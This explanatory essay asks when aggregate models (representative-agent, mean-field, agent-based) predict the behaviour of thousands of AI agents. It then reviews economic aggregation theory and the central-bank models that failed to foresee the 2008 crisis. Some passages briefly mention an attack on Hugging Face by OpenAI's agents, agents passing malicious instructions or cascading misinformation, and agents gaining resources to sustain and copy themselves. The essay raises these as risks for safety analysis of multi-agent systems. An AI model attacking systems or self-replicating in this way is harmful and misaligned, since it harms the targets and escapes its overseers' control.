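# When aggregate models of many AI agents mislead safety analysis

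## What an aggregate model assumes about a population

An aggregate model describes a population by one or a few summary quantities instead of describing each member. Economists use such models for households and banks, engineers for servers in a data center, and epidemiologists for people who catch and spread an infection. AI safety analysts now need them too, because developers have begun to run very large numbers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

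If a developer has tested one agent and will run 10,000 copies of it, what can the developer conclude about the 10,000? The number is realistic, since TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) covers a run of that size, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the resulting proof.

Inferring a population's behavior from one agent's behavior calls for caution. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation alone but together set off a cascade of false belief. Still, this kind of inference sometimes works very well, and insurers rely on it. How well it works depends on the kind of aggregate model the analyst has in mind and on facts about the population that a test of one agent mostly cannot reveal.

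### Four descriptions of the same agents

Suppose the 10,000 agents take requests from a shared queue, and each sometimes fails, for instance by deleting a file it should have kept.

A *representative agent* is a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for the population's total or average choices. The analyst gives it the average workload and the average instructions, works out what it would do, and multiplies by 10,000. The result is exact if the agents are all identical, or if they differ but their choices add up to those of one individual. Economists have aggregation theorems that give the conditions for the second case.

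In a *mean-field model*, each agent responds to the population's average state rather than to particular agents. For example, an analyst might make each agent's chance of failing depend on the share of the 10,000 agents that are failing at that moment, because failed jobs return to the queue and lengthen it. The forecast is then a share that stays the same when agents fail with the chances it implies. Such a model is usually exact only in the limit of an infinite population. A *finite-size effect* is behavior that occurs in a finite population but not in an infinite one.

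Mean-field models are easy to confuse with representative-agent models, partly because the two share vocabulary. A mean-field *game* is a mean-field model in which each agent also picks its best strategy against the average. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) describes it as an interaction between a "representative agent" and the mean field, and treats the economists' representative-agent approach as the special case in which the whole population forms one group. In a mean-field model, some agents can be idle while others are failing, the population still affects each agent, and the analyst can keep as many types of agent as seem useful. A model with one average decision-maker leaves out all of this, so evidence against it is not necessarily evidence against mean-field models.

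*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) recommends mean-field models for large numbers of interchangeable agents that each have little influence and affect one another through an aggregate. Its model of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents covers the several hundred agents that responded to discoveries but leaves out the few that made them.

A *heterogeneous-agent model* is an economic model that tracks the whole distribution of agents' circumstances. It usually assumes that agents optimize and markets clear. For the developer's population, the analyst would record how many agents have each combination of workload and remaining computing budget, assume that every agent spends its budget as well as it can, and find the price of computing time at which demand equals supply.

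An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which each agent has its own rules and state, and aggregate behavior emerges from their interactions. The analyst programs all 10,000 agents with their memories and contacts, then runs the simulation repeatedly with different random draws. The model doesn't have to assume that agents optimize or that markets clear. But someone must supply the rules, and a wrong rule makes the forecast unreliable no matter how many agents follow it.

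### Why averaging works, when it does

Suppose each agent fails on a given day with probability p = 1%, independently of the others. The expected share of failed agents is then 1% for any number of agents N, and only the spread around it depends on N. If a failure scores 1 and anything else scores 0, one agent's score has variance s² = p(1 − p) = 0.0099. The average of N independent scores has variance s²/N, because deviations above and below the mean tend to cancel. With N = 10,000, the standard deviation of the failed share is √(0.0099/10,000), or 0.1 percentage points. The developer should expect about 100 failures a day, with fewer than 80 or more than 120 only about one day in twenty.

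The calculation gives a very precise forecast for 10,000 agents from one agent's failure rate, p. The developer still has to estimate p, and 300 test runs without a failure only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 1%. The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 agents have the same failure rate as the tested agent and that their failures are independent.

### Differences among agents

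Copies of one model start out identical but then diverge. One gets short, easy requests, while another is deep in a long conversation with its memory nearly full. An agent's load is the fraction of its capacity in use. Suppose its probability of failure is the square of its load. If half the agents run at a load of 0.1 and fail 1% of the time, and the other half run at 0.9 and fail 81% of the time, the average failure rate across the population is 41%.

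The average load is 0.5, and an agent at load 0.5 fails 25% of the time. An analyst who tests the agent under average conditions therefore forecasts 2,500 failures, but 4,100 will occur. With a million agents, the forecast would still be 25% and the actual rate 41%, because adding agents reduces random variation but not this bias.

By Jensen's inequality, the average outcome is higher than the outcome at the average circumstances if the curve from circumstances to outcomes bends upward, lower if it bends downward, and the same if it is straight. In the example, the gap of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the load, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. An aggregate model that included both the mean and the variance of load would have made no error.

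This fix depends on the rule being a square. If agents always failed above load 0.8 and never below it, half the population would fail even though an agent at the average load never would, and the analyst would need to know the share of agents above 0.8. Heterogeneity (differences among agents in traits, circumstances, size, connections or information) makes only some summaries unusable, and to choose the right one, the analyst must know how a single agent's failures depend on its circumstances. The developer can at least learn this by testing one agent at many loads instead of at the typical one.

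### Shocks that hit many agents at once

A *common shock* is an event or flaw that affects many agents at once, so its effect does not average out. Copies of one model are exposed to such shocks because they share the same weights and often the same instructions and servers.

Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two agents. The variance of the average adds up N variances of size s² and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρs², and divides the total by N²:

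variance of the average = s²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The part with N under it fades as the population grows. The part that is just ρ stays. A convenient way to express the damage is the *effective number*, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated population:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 agents, a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the failed share is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if the agents were independent. The effective number of agents is about 10, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or 10. Even at ρ = 0.001, which few analysts would notice in data, the effective number is only about 900 and the standard deviation is more than three times what it would be if the agents were independent.

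The share of agents that fail cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 3.1 points around a mean of 1% cannot describe a symmetrical scatter. These figures could come from a flaw that appears on about one day in eleven and makes each agent fail with a probability of about 11%. On those days about 1,100 agents fail together, and on all other days none fail. A developer who tests a single agent over many days finds the same 1% failure rate as in the independent case, and cannot estimate ρ from that agent's record.

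*Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which all agents always do the same thing. Even if a model correctly forecasts that each agent fails with probability p, the share of the population that fails is still either 0 or 1.

The analyst can fix this by adding the shock to the model. On a day when the flaw is present, the agents in the example fail independently again, and the failed share stays close to 11%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The analyst then has to forecast whether the flaw will be present, and averages over agents don't help with that.

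### Populations that can settle in more than one way

*Multistability* means that the same population can settle into any of two or more stable states, depending on its history or on chance. At a seated concert, for example, if everyone is sitting, everyone can see, so nobody has much reason to stand. But if the front rows stand, the people behind them have to stand too, and then nobody can sit down again without losing the view. Two audiences with identical tastes can therefore end up in different states, one sitting and one standing, because a dozen people near the stage at one concert stood up during the first song.

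Asking one listener whether they prefer to sit tells a concert organizer very little about whether the audience will end up sitting or standing. Averaging over many concerts is in a way worse. If half of all concerts end with everyone standing and half with everyone seated, the average concert has half its audience standing, but hardly any real concert stays in that state. A mean-field model can in principle represent both outcomes, because the equation for a self-sustaining share of people standing may have several solutions, as it can for groups of language models that follow their majority. It is a mistake to report just one of these solutions as the forecast.

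Interaction can also make outcomes diverge when there is only one stable state. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that a lone agent judged two security alerts almost alike, but a group of twelve responded to one alert clearly differently than to the other. They also found that a mean-field forecast with a single stable state came close to how the group behaved under attack.

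### How large the error is

Economists and mathematicians have long known that averages can mislead. Bounds on the error for populations whose members all differ are much more recent.

Cont and Hu begin with a game of N players who may differ in their rewards, in how they move from one state to another, and in where they start. They sort the players into groups, replace the members of each group by identical stand-ins with averaged traits, and treat each group as infinitely large. They solve this simpler game and hand every real player the strategy of its group. Then they ask how much a real player could gain by dropping that strategy while everyone else keeps to it. This gain is the player's exploitability, and when it is zero for everyone the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem bounds the average over players:

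average exploitability in the real game ≤ average exploitability in the mean-field game + finite-population error + heterogeneity error

The finite-population error comes from treating a finite group, such as 5,000 agents, as infinite. If agents have finitely many states and actions, this error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. The heterogeneity error measures how far real agents are from their stand-ins in the model, and it does not fall as the population grows. It averages differences in rewards over all agents, but for differences in how agents move between states, it counts only the largest. One agent with unusual dynamics therefore counts in full, however many ordinary agents there are.

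Cont and Hu use the theorem to ask how accurate a representative agent is. Their example is a market of firms of two types, with shares α and 1 − α, that differ only in what they pay for raw material, c₁ or c₂. Lumping the firms together costs a heterogeneity error proportional to √(α(1 − α))·|c₁ − c₂|. Separating them removes that error but makes the groups smaller, which multiplies the finite-population error by √α + √(1 − α), a factor of at most 1.41. The single-group model is certain to have the worse bound once the number of firms exceeds

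N* = K/(α(1 − α)|c₁ − c₂|²)

where K collects the constants of the problem. Halving the difference between the types quadruples this threshold, and a 99-to-1 mix has a threshold about 25 times that of an even one. For the developer the direction of the result is the interesting part. One might expect a crude average to become safer as a population grows. Relative to a model with two types, it becomes worse, because scatter no longer hides the bias. For large populations, Cont and Hu show that finding the best groups comes close to K-means clustering, a standard method of sorting data points around K centers, so an analyst with data on the agents' traits can do it in practice.

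The theorem has a narrower use than its form suggests because it bounds exploitability, not forecast error. Low exploitability means that agents have little to gain by leaving the predicted strategy. In a game with two equilibria, this is true of both, so low exploitability doesn't show which one the agents will play. Cont and Hu also assume that players' next states are independent given the current situation, which leaves out common shocks.

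Ying comes closer to the developer's question by bounding the error in forecasts of the share of agents in each state after the population has run for a long time. Each of M agents has its own randomly drawn parameter and moves among finitely many states at rates that depend on its own state, its parameter and the population's mix of states. Older results, going back to Thomas Kurtz in the 1970s, cover such systems over a limited time. Ying proves that, if six conditions hold, the long-run mean-square distance between the actual shares and the mean-field forecast shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so a hundred times as many agents make the typical error ten times smaller.

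| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1, bounded rates | Events per hour grow no faster than the number of agents | Every agent messaging every other, so that traffic grows with the square of the population |
| A2, bounded jumps | One event changes the state of at most a fixed number of agents | Common shocks, such as a bad update that reaches all 10,000 at once |
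| A3, smoothness | Agents' responses vary gradually with the state of the population | Sudden switches, such as "stop once half the others have stopped" |
| A4, stability | From any start, the mean-field path settles at the same equilibrium, and soon enough | Several stable states, or cycles that never end |
| A5, robustness | Changing one agent shifts the later course of the whole by an amount of order 1/M | One agent tipping the whole population |
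| A6, regular equilibrium | A small change in the mix of types moves the equilibrium by a proportionally small amount | Populations in which a few more agents of one type change the outcome a lot |

An earlier theorem of Ying's, for identical agents, relied mainly on stability. When agents differ, the guarantee also requires assumptions A5 and A6. Heterogeneity can invalidate a representative-agent model, but the mean-field model still holds under these additional assumptions.

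Ying checks the conditions on a model of an epidemic that could also describe a malicious instruction that agents pass to one another. An infected agent recovers after one unit of time on average and contacts one other agent per unit of time. The contacted agent catches the infection with probability θ, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and a source outside the population infects healthy agents at rate α. All six conditions hold. With α = 0.1, solving Ying's equation gives an infected share of 14.7%, and giving every agent the average θ of 0.5 gives 14.8%. The average introduces little error here, although the agents differ as much as the model allows, because the outcome is nearly linear in θ over this range. In the load example, the outcome was strongly nonlinear and the agents varied widely, and the error was 16 percentage points.

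The same example shows that an error that shrinks as 1/M can still be large for a particular M. One constant in the proof is 2/α² + 1/(2α), which is 205 when α = 0.1 and 20,050 when α = 0.01. If agents rarely catch the infection from outside, 10,000 of them may therefore be too few to guarantee a small error. *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) partly addresses this with explicit formulas for the 1/M correction to the average and for the size of the fluctuations. The formulas need stronger conditions, including a return to equilibrium at an exponential rate from every starting point. Ying verifies these conditions for servers of different speeds, where each arriving job looks at two servers picked at random and joins the shorter queue.

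A developer who has tested one agent in isolation has no evidence on A2, A4 or A5, since these concern what happens to many agents at once or what agents do to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. This is harder and slower than testing one agent, and the result can depend on the size of the population tested. In the model of *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), agents become more capable by collaborating, so every population a laboratory tests may fail to acquire the resources to sustain and copy itself, even though a larger population of the same agents would grow. Ying's theorem holds each agent's rules fixed as M increases, but if what an agent can do changes with the number of agents, a trial that finds no problem with 100 agents is weak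 evidence about 10,000.

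## One consumer standing for all consumers

Economists have let one individual stand for many since at least 1881, when Francis Edgeworth described a single dealer as a "representative particular" with a class of competitors in the background. Their most exact work on when this is legitimate concerns consumer demand. There, a single imaginary shopper with everyone's combined income must buy exactly what all the real shoppers buy in total.

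### Gorman's condition

W. M. Gorman answered the question in 1953 for the case in which the shopper must match the total however people divide the income among themselves. Write p for prices, yᵢ for person i's income and Dᵢ for what person i buys. The representative's demand D must then satisfy

D(p, y₁ + … + y_N) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + D_N(p, y_N)

for every list of incomes. Suppose one household spends 30 cents of its next dollar on food and another spends 10 cents. Moving $1,000 from the first to the second leaves total income unchanged but cuts food purchases by $200, so no function of total income can give the right answer both before and after. Everyone must therefore spend the same fraction of the next dollar on food. And since the dollar could come from a rich person or a poor one, that fraction can't depend on income either. If each person's spending on a good is plotted against income,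 the plots must be parallel straight lines, for every good and at all prices.

People's lines may differ in height, so one person may spend $3,000 a year more on food than another at every income level. But a cleaner and a billionaire must divide an extra dollar among goods in the same way. Gorman later showed what this requires of preferences. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, summarize the requirement as essentially two cases. Either everyone spends all additional income on the same good, or everyone has identical, homothetic preferences, meaning that they buy twice as much of everything when twice as rich.

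A single consumer can stand for many exactly if it only has to do so for one distribution of income. Say Ann always spends 50% of her income on food and Bob always spends 10%. If their incomes are equal, a single consumer who spends 30% on food reproduces their total purchases exactly, at any prices. If Ann receives three quarters of the income, that consumer must spend 40% on food instead. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) builds on this idea, which goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale around 1960. For any population with homothetic preferences and given incomes, an exact aggregate consumer exists. Its preferences are an income-weighted average of the members' preferences, written in a suitable form, so it changes when the distribution of income changes.

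### What carries over from individuals to the total

In most markets, prices change the distribution of income. A rise in the price of wheat makes wheat farmers richer and bakers poorer. The simplest model with this feature is an exchange economy, in which people start with stocks of goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want to hold minus the amount they own. The market's excess demand is the sum of everyone's excess demands, and the economy is in equilibrium when prices make it zero for every good.

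In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked what the total inherits if every individual is a textbook consumer with well-behaved preferences. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the three properties that survive:

- Continuity: a small change in prices changes excess demand only a little.
- Walras' law: at any prices, the total value of excess demand is zero, because each person's purchases and sales balance.
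- Dependence on relative prices alone: doubling every price changes nothing.

Other properties of individual demand need not carry over to the total. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, there is a population of textbook consumers whose total excess demand equals it at all prices above a chosen minimum, however small. So the population may choose bundle x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which no textbook consumer would do.

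An example makes the consequences concrete. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that, over some region of relative prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial. So let p be the relative price of wheat, and let its excess demand be

z(p) = −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)

Excess demand, z, is zero at prices of 1, 2 and 3, so the economy has three equilibria. Economists usually assume that the price rises when people want more wheat than there is and falls when they want less. Under this assumption, the price falls toward 1 from p = 1.5, where z is −0.375, and rises toward 3 from p = 2.5, where z is +0.375. The equilibrium at 2 is unstable, and the other two are stable. The market is therefore multistable even though everyone in it is perfectly rational, and an analyst who knew all their tastes and possessions still could not tell which of the two stable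 prices would prevail.

A representative consumer removes the difficulty by assumption. A single consumer has nobody to trade with, so the equilibrium price is the one at which that consumer is content to keep what they already own. For a textbook consumer there is only one such price, and it is stable. Macroeconomists want a unique, stable equilibrium because they evaluate a policy by comparing the equilibrium before and after it, and the comparison means little if there are several equilibria at either point. Kirman argues that they assume a representative consumer to get the uniqueness and stability that the underlying model doesn't provide.

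A market in which everyone responds only to prices already has the mean-field form, because prices summarize what everyone else is doing. Such a market can have all three equilibria, so the theorem is not an argument against mean-field models.

### Kirman's four objections

Kirman wanted to give the representative agent "a decent burial" and raised four objections to it. The first is that nothing in theory justifies treating the sum of individual choices as one individual's choice, as Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu had shown. In the second and third, he concedes progressively more to show that the representative agent can still mislead.

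Kirman's second objection is that even if a representative matches the population's choices today, it may respond differently from the population when a policy changes. One example involves margin requirements, which set how much of a stock purchase investors must pay for with their own money. Suppose a market has equal numbers of bold and cautious investors, each with $100. Each bold investor borrows $80 from a cautious one and holds $180 of stock, while each cautious investor holds $20 of stock and $80 of loans. The average investor holds $100 of stock and owes nothing. A regulator now requires investors to cover at least 60% of their stock with their own money. The average investor already covers 100%, so a model with one investor predicts no effect. But each bold investor can now hold at most $167 of stock, and the price has to fall until cautious investors are willing to buy the rest.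 An economist who fits a new representative afterward will find that it seems more afraid of risk, although no investor's tastes have changed.

Even the direction of a margin requirement's effect on volatility depends on which investors it constrains. *Animal Spirits, Margin Requirements, and Stock Price Volatility* (Kupiec and Sharpe, 1991) models investors whose willingness to bear risk differs, with a mix that changes at random from one generation to the next. In this model, a binding margin requirement can make stock prices more or less volatile. According to *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity* (Kupiec, 1997), the requirement dampens price swings if it restrains irrational optimists, but makes prices drop further than they should if it stops people who would have bought after a fall. Kupiec's review of the evidence found no stable relationship between US margin requirements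 and volatility, which is at least compatible with an effect that changes sign.

Economists adopted representative agents largely to avoid this kind of failure. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that statistical rules fitted to past behavior break down when policy changes, because people adapt. Models built on an individual's preferences were supposed to be safer, because preferences were assumed not to change with policy. But a representative agent's fitted preferences are themselves a statistical summary of a population, and they stay accurate only while policy doesn't change the relevant differences between people. An AI developer who fits an average agent to last month's logs and then limits the memory of the busiest agents has the same problem.

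### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's third objection applies even if the representative matches the population's purchases at all prices and incomes, before and after any change. The representative may still prefer situation A to situation B when every person it represents prefers B to A. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, and his *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) gives a much more dramatic one.

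Two people with equal incomes buy two goods, and only the price of good 1 changes. At first, one person spends about 81% of income on good 1 whatever its price, while the other always uses three units of good 1 with each unit of good 2. Jerison chose these numbers so that if the price of good 1 doubles, each person needs exactly 75% more income to be as well off as before.

Jerison then changes their tastes so that their demand for good 1 collapses if they become even slightly worse off than at the start. Otherwise, they buy what they bought before. This doesn't affect the 75%, because the compensation a person needs for a price rise depends only on what they buy while fully compensated, and those purchases haven't changed.

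The representative's compensation is based on average purchases. As the price of good 1 rises in small steps, income rises each time by enough to cover the higher cost of the average amount bought. When price and income both equal 1, the two people buy 0.81 and 0.75 units of good 1, an average of 0.78. Compensation based on that average is slightly too small for the first person, who becomes worse off and nearly stops buying good 1. The average then drops, so the next payments are too small for the second person, who also nearly stops. With both people buying almost none of good 1, further increases in its price seem to cost the representative almost nothing. By the time the price has doubled, the representative has needed only 12% more income.

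If the price doubles while everyone's income rises by 40%, the representative consumer prefers the new situation, since a 12% rise was enough to offset the higher price. Both actual people prefer the old situation, because each needed a 75% rise. The same reversal happens for any rise in income between 12% and 75%.

An economist who sees only average purchases could not detect this. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) argues more generally that average demand alone can't distinguish a representative consumer that only reproduces choices from one whose preferences are also a sound guide to welfare. With data on how purchases vary across people, economists can test the conditions for the second kind.

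Jerison's results are mostly reassuring about how much this matters in practice. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the population. Jerison (2006), a later version of the same paper, shows that reversals as large as the one above require a Giffen good, one that the representative buys more of when its price rises. If the representative instead spends fixed shares of income on two goods, as in many simple models, and one price doubles, the compensation it requires is within about 6% of what the actual consumers need. For two examples with preferences typical of macroeconomics, Jerison found gaps of 2.2% and 3.4%. Kirman is right that the representative's preferences cannot in general settle which situation is better. But when a policy's estimated benefit is large compared with these gaps, any error in the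 estimate is unlikely to come from such a reversal.

### Tests that reject the wrong thing

Kirman's fourth objection is that any test of a representative-agent model against data tests a hypothesis about how people behave together with the hypothesis that the population behaves like one person. If the test fails, it doesn't show which hypothesis is false.

Kirman's main example is the permanent income hypothesis, the idea that people spend according to the income they expect over the long run. Changes in US labor income tend to last, so a single consumer who follows the hypothesis should adjust spending strongly to each change. Actual total consumption is much smoother, which many economists took as evidence against the hypothesis. Richard Clarida then modeled people of different ages who all follow the hypothesis and save for retirement. He found that their total consumption is about as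 smooth as actual consumption, so the mismatch may have come from modeling all consumers as one.

A single consumer can often still represent a population if it is given more unusual preferences, but Jackson and Yariv show that this quickly becomes awkward. Economists often describe a person's risk aversion by a coefficient that stays the same whatever the stakes. If two equal groups with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 share a common reward, adding up their utilities gives a combined coefficient of 0.5 for a reward of 1 but about 0.24 for a reward of 100. The representative consumer becomes less risk-averse as the stakes rise, though nobody in the population does. When each person consumes separately, Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative with the same kind of utility function as its population exists only if utility is linear in consumption.

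### Replies

Yves Balasko objected that Debreu's theorem ignores prices close to zero. When a good is nearly free, people want enormous amounts of it, which rules out many of the functions that the theorem seems to allow. Kirman replied that the restriction doesn't materially affect the argument, and he seems right about uniqueness. Huge demand at low prices guarantees that the curve for wheat starts above zero, but the curve can still cross zero three times on its way down.

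A more interesting reply comes from Kirman's own paper. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch had proved in 1986 that making people more alike does not guarantee well-behaved aggregate demand. Even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, total excess demand can still take any of the shapes that Debreu's theorem allows. Large differences, however, can help. If each shopper abruptly switches from butter to margarine at some price, identical shoppers all switch at once, whereas 10,000 shoppers with different switching points produce a smooth demand curve. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which sufficiently spread-out preferences make equilibrium unique and stable, even if people are rational only in staying within their budgets. Individual rationality does not explain the well-behaved aggregate demand in that example, so differences among people can make an aggregate model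 work while removing the justification for a representative agent.

The most common defense of treating all consumers as one is practical. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes have only market-level data and so must use aggregate demand. Arthur Lewbel, who studied the conditions for exact aggregation, called the usual assumption illegitimate but predicted that economists would keep it because it simplifies so much. There is also some evidence for the assumption. According to Jerison, total demand over time rarely violates the rules of consistent choice that a single consumer would obey, though this is a fairly lenient test. Choices in two years can be inconsistent only if each year's basket was affordable in the other, and in a growing economy the later basket was usually not affordable in the earlier year.

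### How large an error the theorems imply

Gorman's theorem gives conditions for zero error, but small departures from them may cause only small errors. If two groups spend 10 and 12 cents of their next dollar on food, moving $1 billion between them changes food purchases by about $20 million. The error is the amount of income moved times the difference in how much of an extra dollar each group spends on the good, and economists can estimate both. A model with a single household may therefore be accurate enough for a policy that shifts little income, or that shifts it between people who spend extra income similarly. For other policies, economists can use models that track the full distribution of households.

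The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem can't be used to estimate the error from treating many consumers as one. It shows that for any given misbehavior in total demand, some population of textbook consumers produces it, but not how common such populations are or whether any real economy resembles one. Kirman and Koch's result for nearly identical people has the same limitation. They first fix the small differences in income and then look for preferences, however peculiar, that turn those differences into the desired curve, so their result doesn't show that small differences cause large errors when preferences are ordinary.

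Because of the theorem, economists can't infer a single stable equilibrium from the fact that individuals are rational. To rely on one, they need evidence about the population, such as how incomes and spending patterns are distributed. A good forecasting record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an economy that has stayed near one stable equilibrium for decades produces the same data whether or not another exists. The representative-household models that central banks were using when the 2008 crisis began had been fitted to mostly calm decades of this kind.

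## The central-bank models that met the 2008 crisis

Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, among other tools, to forecast growth and inflation and to compare possible interest-rate decisions. These models follow an economy through random shocks and require the plans of households, firms and government to fit together in every period. Before 2008 they usually had a representative household. They missed the worst recession since the 1930s mostly because the leading models had no banks and economists solved them in a form that rules out sudden collapse, though many critics blamed the representative household.

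### The Lucas critique

Older central-bank models consisted of statistical relationships between totals. The best-known relationship was the Phillips curve, which linked high inflation to low unemployment. It is the standard example of Robert Lucas's warning about such relationships, because it depends on how much inflation people expect.

Suppose unemployment equals 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. While everyone expects 2% inflation, each extra point of inflation in the data comes with half a point less unemployment. A central bank that relies on this pattern will forecast 3% unemployment if it raises inflation to 6%. The forecast will be right only until people come to expect 6% inflation, at which point unemployment will return to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

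Lucas's remedy was to model people's tastes and the available technology, which policy presumably does not change, and then work out how people would behave under each policy. In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) add that economists have to experiment on such models because they cannot run randomized trials on real economies, which would be the best way to learn what a new policy does.

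Neither argument requires a single household, which economists added because it made the models solvable. Bruegel's *Microfoundations in Macroeconomics* (2012), a review of the debate, reports the economist Kevin Hoover's complaint that the representative agent is just another aggregate described in microeconomic terms. It also reports the doubt that even real individuals' aversion to risk may change with policy.

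### How the Smets–Wouters model works

*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) describes the US economy with 14 equations for 14 quantities, including output, consumption, investment, wages, inflation and the interest rate. Most later work uses this model as its benchmark.

The household comes first. It lives forever, can always borrow, and chooses how much to work and spend so as to be as well off as possible over its whole future. It also has habits, so its satisfaction depends on how its spending compares with past spending. With Smets and Wouters' average estimates put in, and a term for hours worked left out, its choice comes to

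consumption now = 0.41 × consumption last quarter + 0.59 × expected consumption next quarter − 0.12 × (real interest rate + risk premium)

where every quantity is a deviation from its normal path. Habit produces the first term and foresight the second. The third is the reward for waiting: when saving pays more, the household postpones spending.

Firms produce slightly different goods and set their own prices, but in any quarter only a random fraction of them can choose a new price. Unions set wages under the same kind of restriction. Because prices and wages adjust slowly, a change in the interest rate affects output and jobs before it affects inflation. Firms and households also find it costly to change the rate of investment quickly. The central bank follows a rule of gradually raising its interest rate when inflation or output is high.

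Left alone, this economy would grow smoothly forever. Seven kinds of random shock disturb it:

| Shock | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity | How much firms produce with given labor and capital |
| Investment technology | How much new capital a given amount of investment creates |
| Risk premium | The gap between the central bank's interest rate and the return households require |
| Spending | Government purchases and net exports |
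| Price mark-up | How far firms price above their costs |
| Wage mark-up | How far unions push wages above what workers would accept |
| Monetary policy | Departures of the central bank from its rule |

Smets and Wouters estimated the model on seven US data series from 1966 to 2004. They used a Bayesian method, starting with a plausible range for each number and updating it with the data. For example, their initial estimate of the chance that a firm cannot choose a new price in a given quarter was 50%, and the data raised it to 66%, which means prices last about three quarters on average. Most of the numbers that describe behavior came out similar for 1966–1979 and 1984–2004, although monetary policy differed between the two periods. That is some evidence that the model avoids the Lucas critique. Unlike a taste, though, the 66% would surely fall if inflation rose sharply, because firms would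 revise prices more often. Christiano and colleagues accept that this way of modeling sticky prices makes sense only when inflation is moderate.

The last step is linearization. The household's and firms' exact decision rules are curves, and Smets and Wouters replaced each curve with the straight line that touches it at the normal growth path. Christiano and colleagues say nearly everyone did this before the crisis because the lines were very accurate for shocks of the size seen since the Second World War, statisticians had good tools for linear systems, and computers could not yet solve and estimate large nonlinear models.

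### What these choices ruled out

In a linear model, a shock ten times as large has ten times the effect, whatever state the economy is in. The model also has a single resting point. For example, if next quarter's gap from normal is always 0.9 times this quarter's, an economy 10% below normal will be 9% below it a quarter later, then 8.1%, with the gap shrinking toward zero. A curved rule could have several resting points, as the wheat market with three equilibria did, but a straight-line approximation around one of them leaves out the others.

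In a linearized model, interest rates can also go below zero. During the recession, the central bank's usual rule implied a negative rate, which the Federal Reserve could not set. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*, found that the linear model can account for the actual rate of about 0.25% only by adding a series of surprise decisions to tighten policy.

A nonlinear version of the model would still not have produced a banking panic, because the model had no banks. Smets and Wouters represented financial trouble as a random rise in the risk premium, with no cause inside the model. They estimated that only about a fifth of such a rise remains after one quarter. In the decades they studied, financial trouble usually passed quickly.

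The crisis began among shadow banks, which borrowed for short periods to hold long-term assets without the protection of deposit insurance or the Federal Reserve. Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki later built a DSGE model of a panic among them, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with a simple balance sheet. Shadow banks hold assets worth 120 and owe 100. If they all had to sell at once, the assets would fetch less than 120 but still more than 100, so no creditor needs to worry about what the others do. Then falling house prices reduce the value of the assets to 110, or 95 in a fire sale. The banks can still pay if creditors keep renewing their loans, but a creditor who expects the others to refuse should refuse too. The fall in asset values has therefore created a second equilibrium, in which all the creditors refuse and the whole system fails because the banks sell everything and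 are still 5 short.

This example is a mean-field model because each creditor responds to the combined behavior of the others. It can produce a panic even if all the creditors are identical. Merging them into a single representative creditor would remove the panic, since a sole creditor doesn't have to worry about others withdrawing.

### Forecasts of 2008 and 2009

Smets and Wouters had compared their model's forecasts for 1990 to 2004 with those of vector autoregressions, statistical models that forecast several series from their recent values without economic theory. Their model was about as accurate as the better of two such models one quarter ahead, and clearly more accurate than both at longer horizons of up to three years. But the test covered a calm period, so it was weak evidence about how the model would perform in a crisis.

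Del Negro and Schorfheide later added data on long-run inflation expectations to the model and reran it using only the figures available on three dates in the crisis. They compared its forecasts with the average of the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. In October 2007 the professionals expected growth of at least 0.5% a quarter, while the model's forecast for the first quarter of 2008 was barely above zero, closer to the slowdown that followed. Neither set of forecasts predicted the collapse after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Output fell by 1.7% in the fourth quarter, an annual rate of more than 6%.

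| Forecast of growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 | Made in July 2008 | Made in January 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smets–Wouters model | Weak but positive | +0.5% |
| With financial frictions | About 0 | 0 |
| With frictions and the latest financial data | About 0 | About −1.3% |
| Blue Chip professionals | Weak but positive | About −1.3% |
| Actual | −1.7% | −1.7% |

The quarter in the table was already over by January 2009. Professional forecasters had seen that quarter's markets and news, but the basic model's data ended in September, which left it in "la-la land", as Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide put it in a New York Fed blog post.

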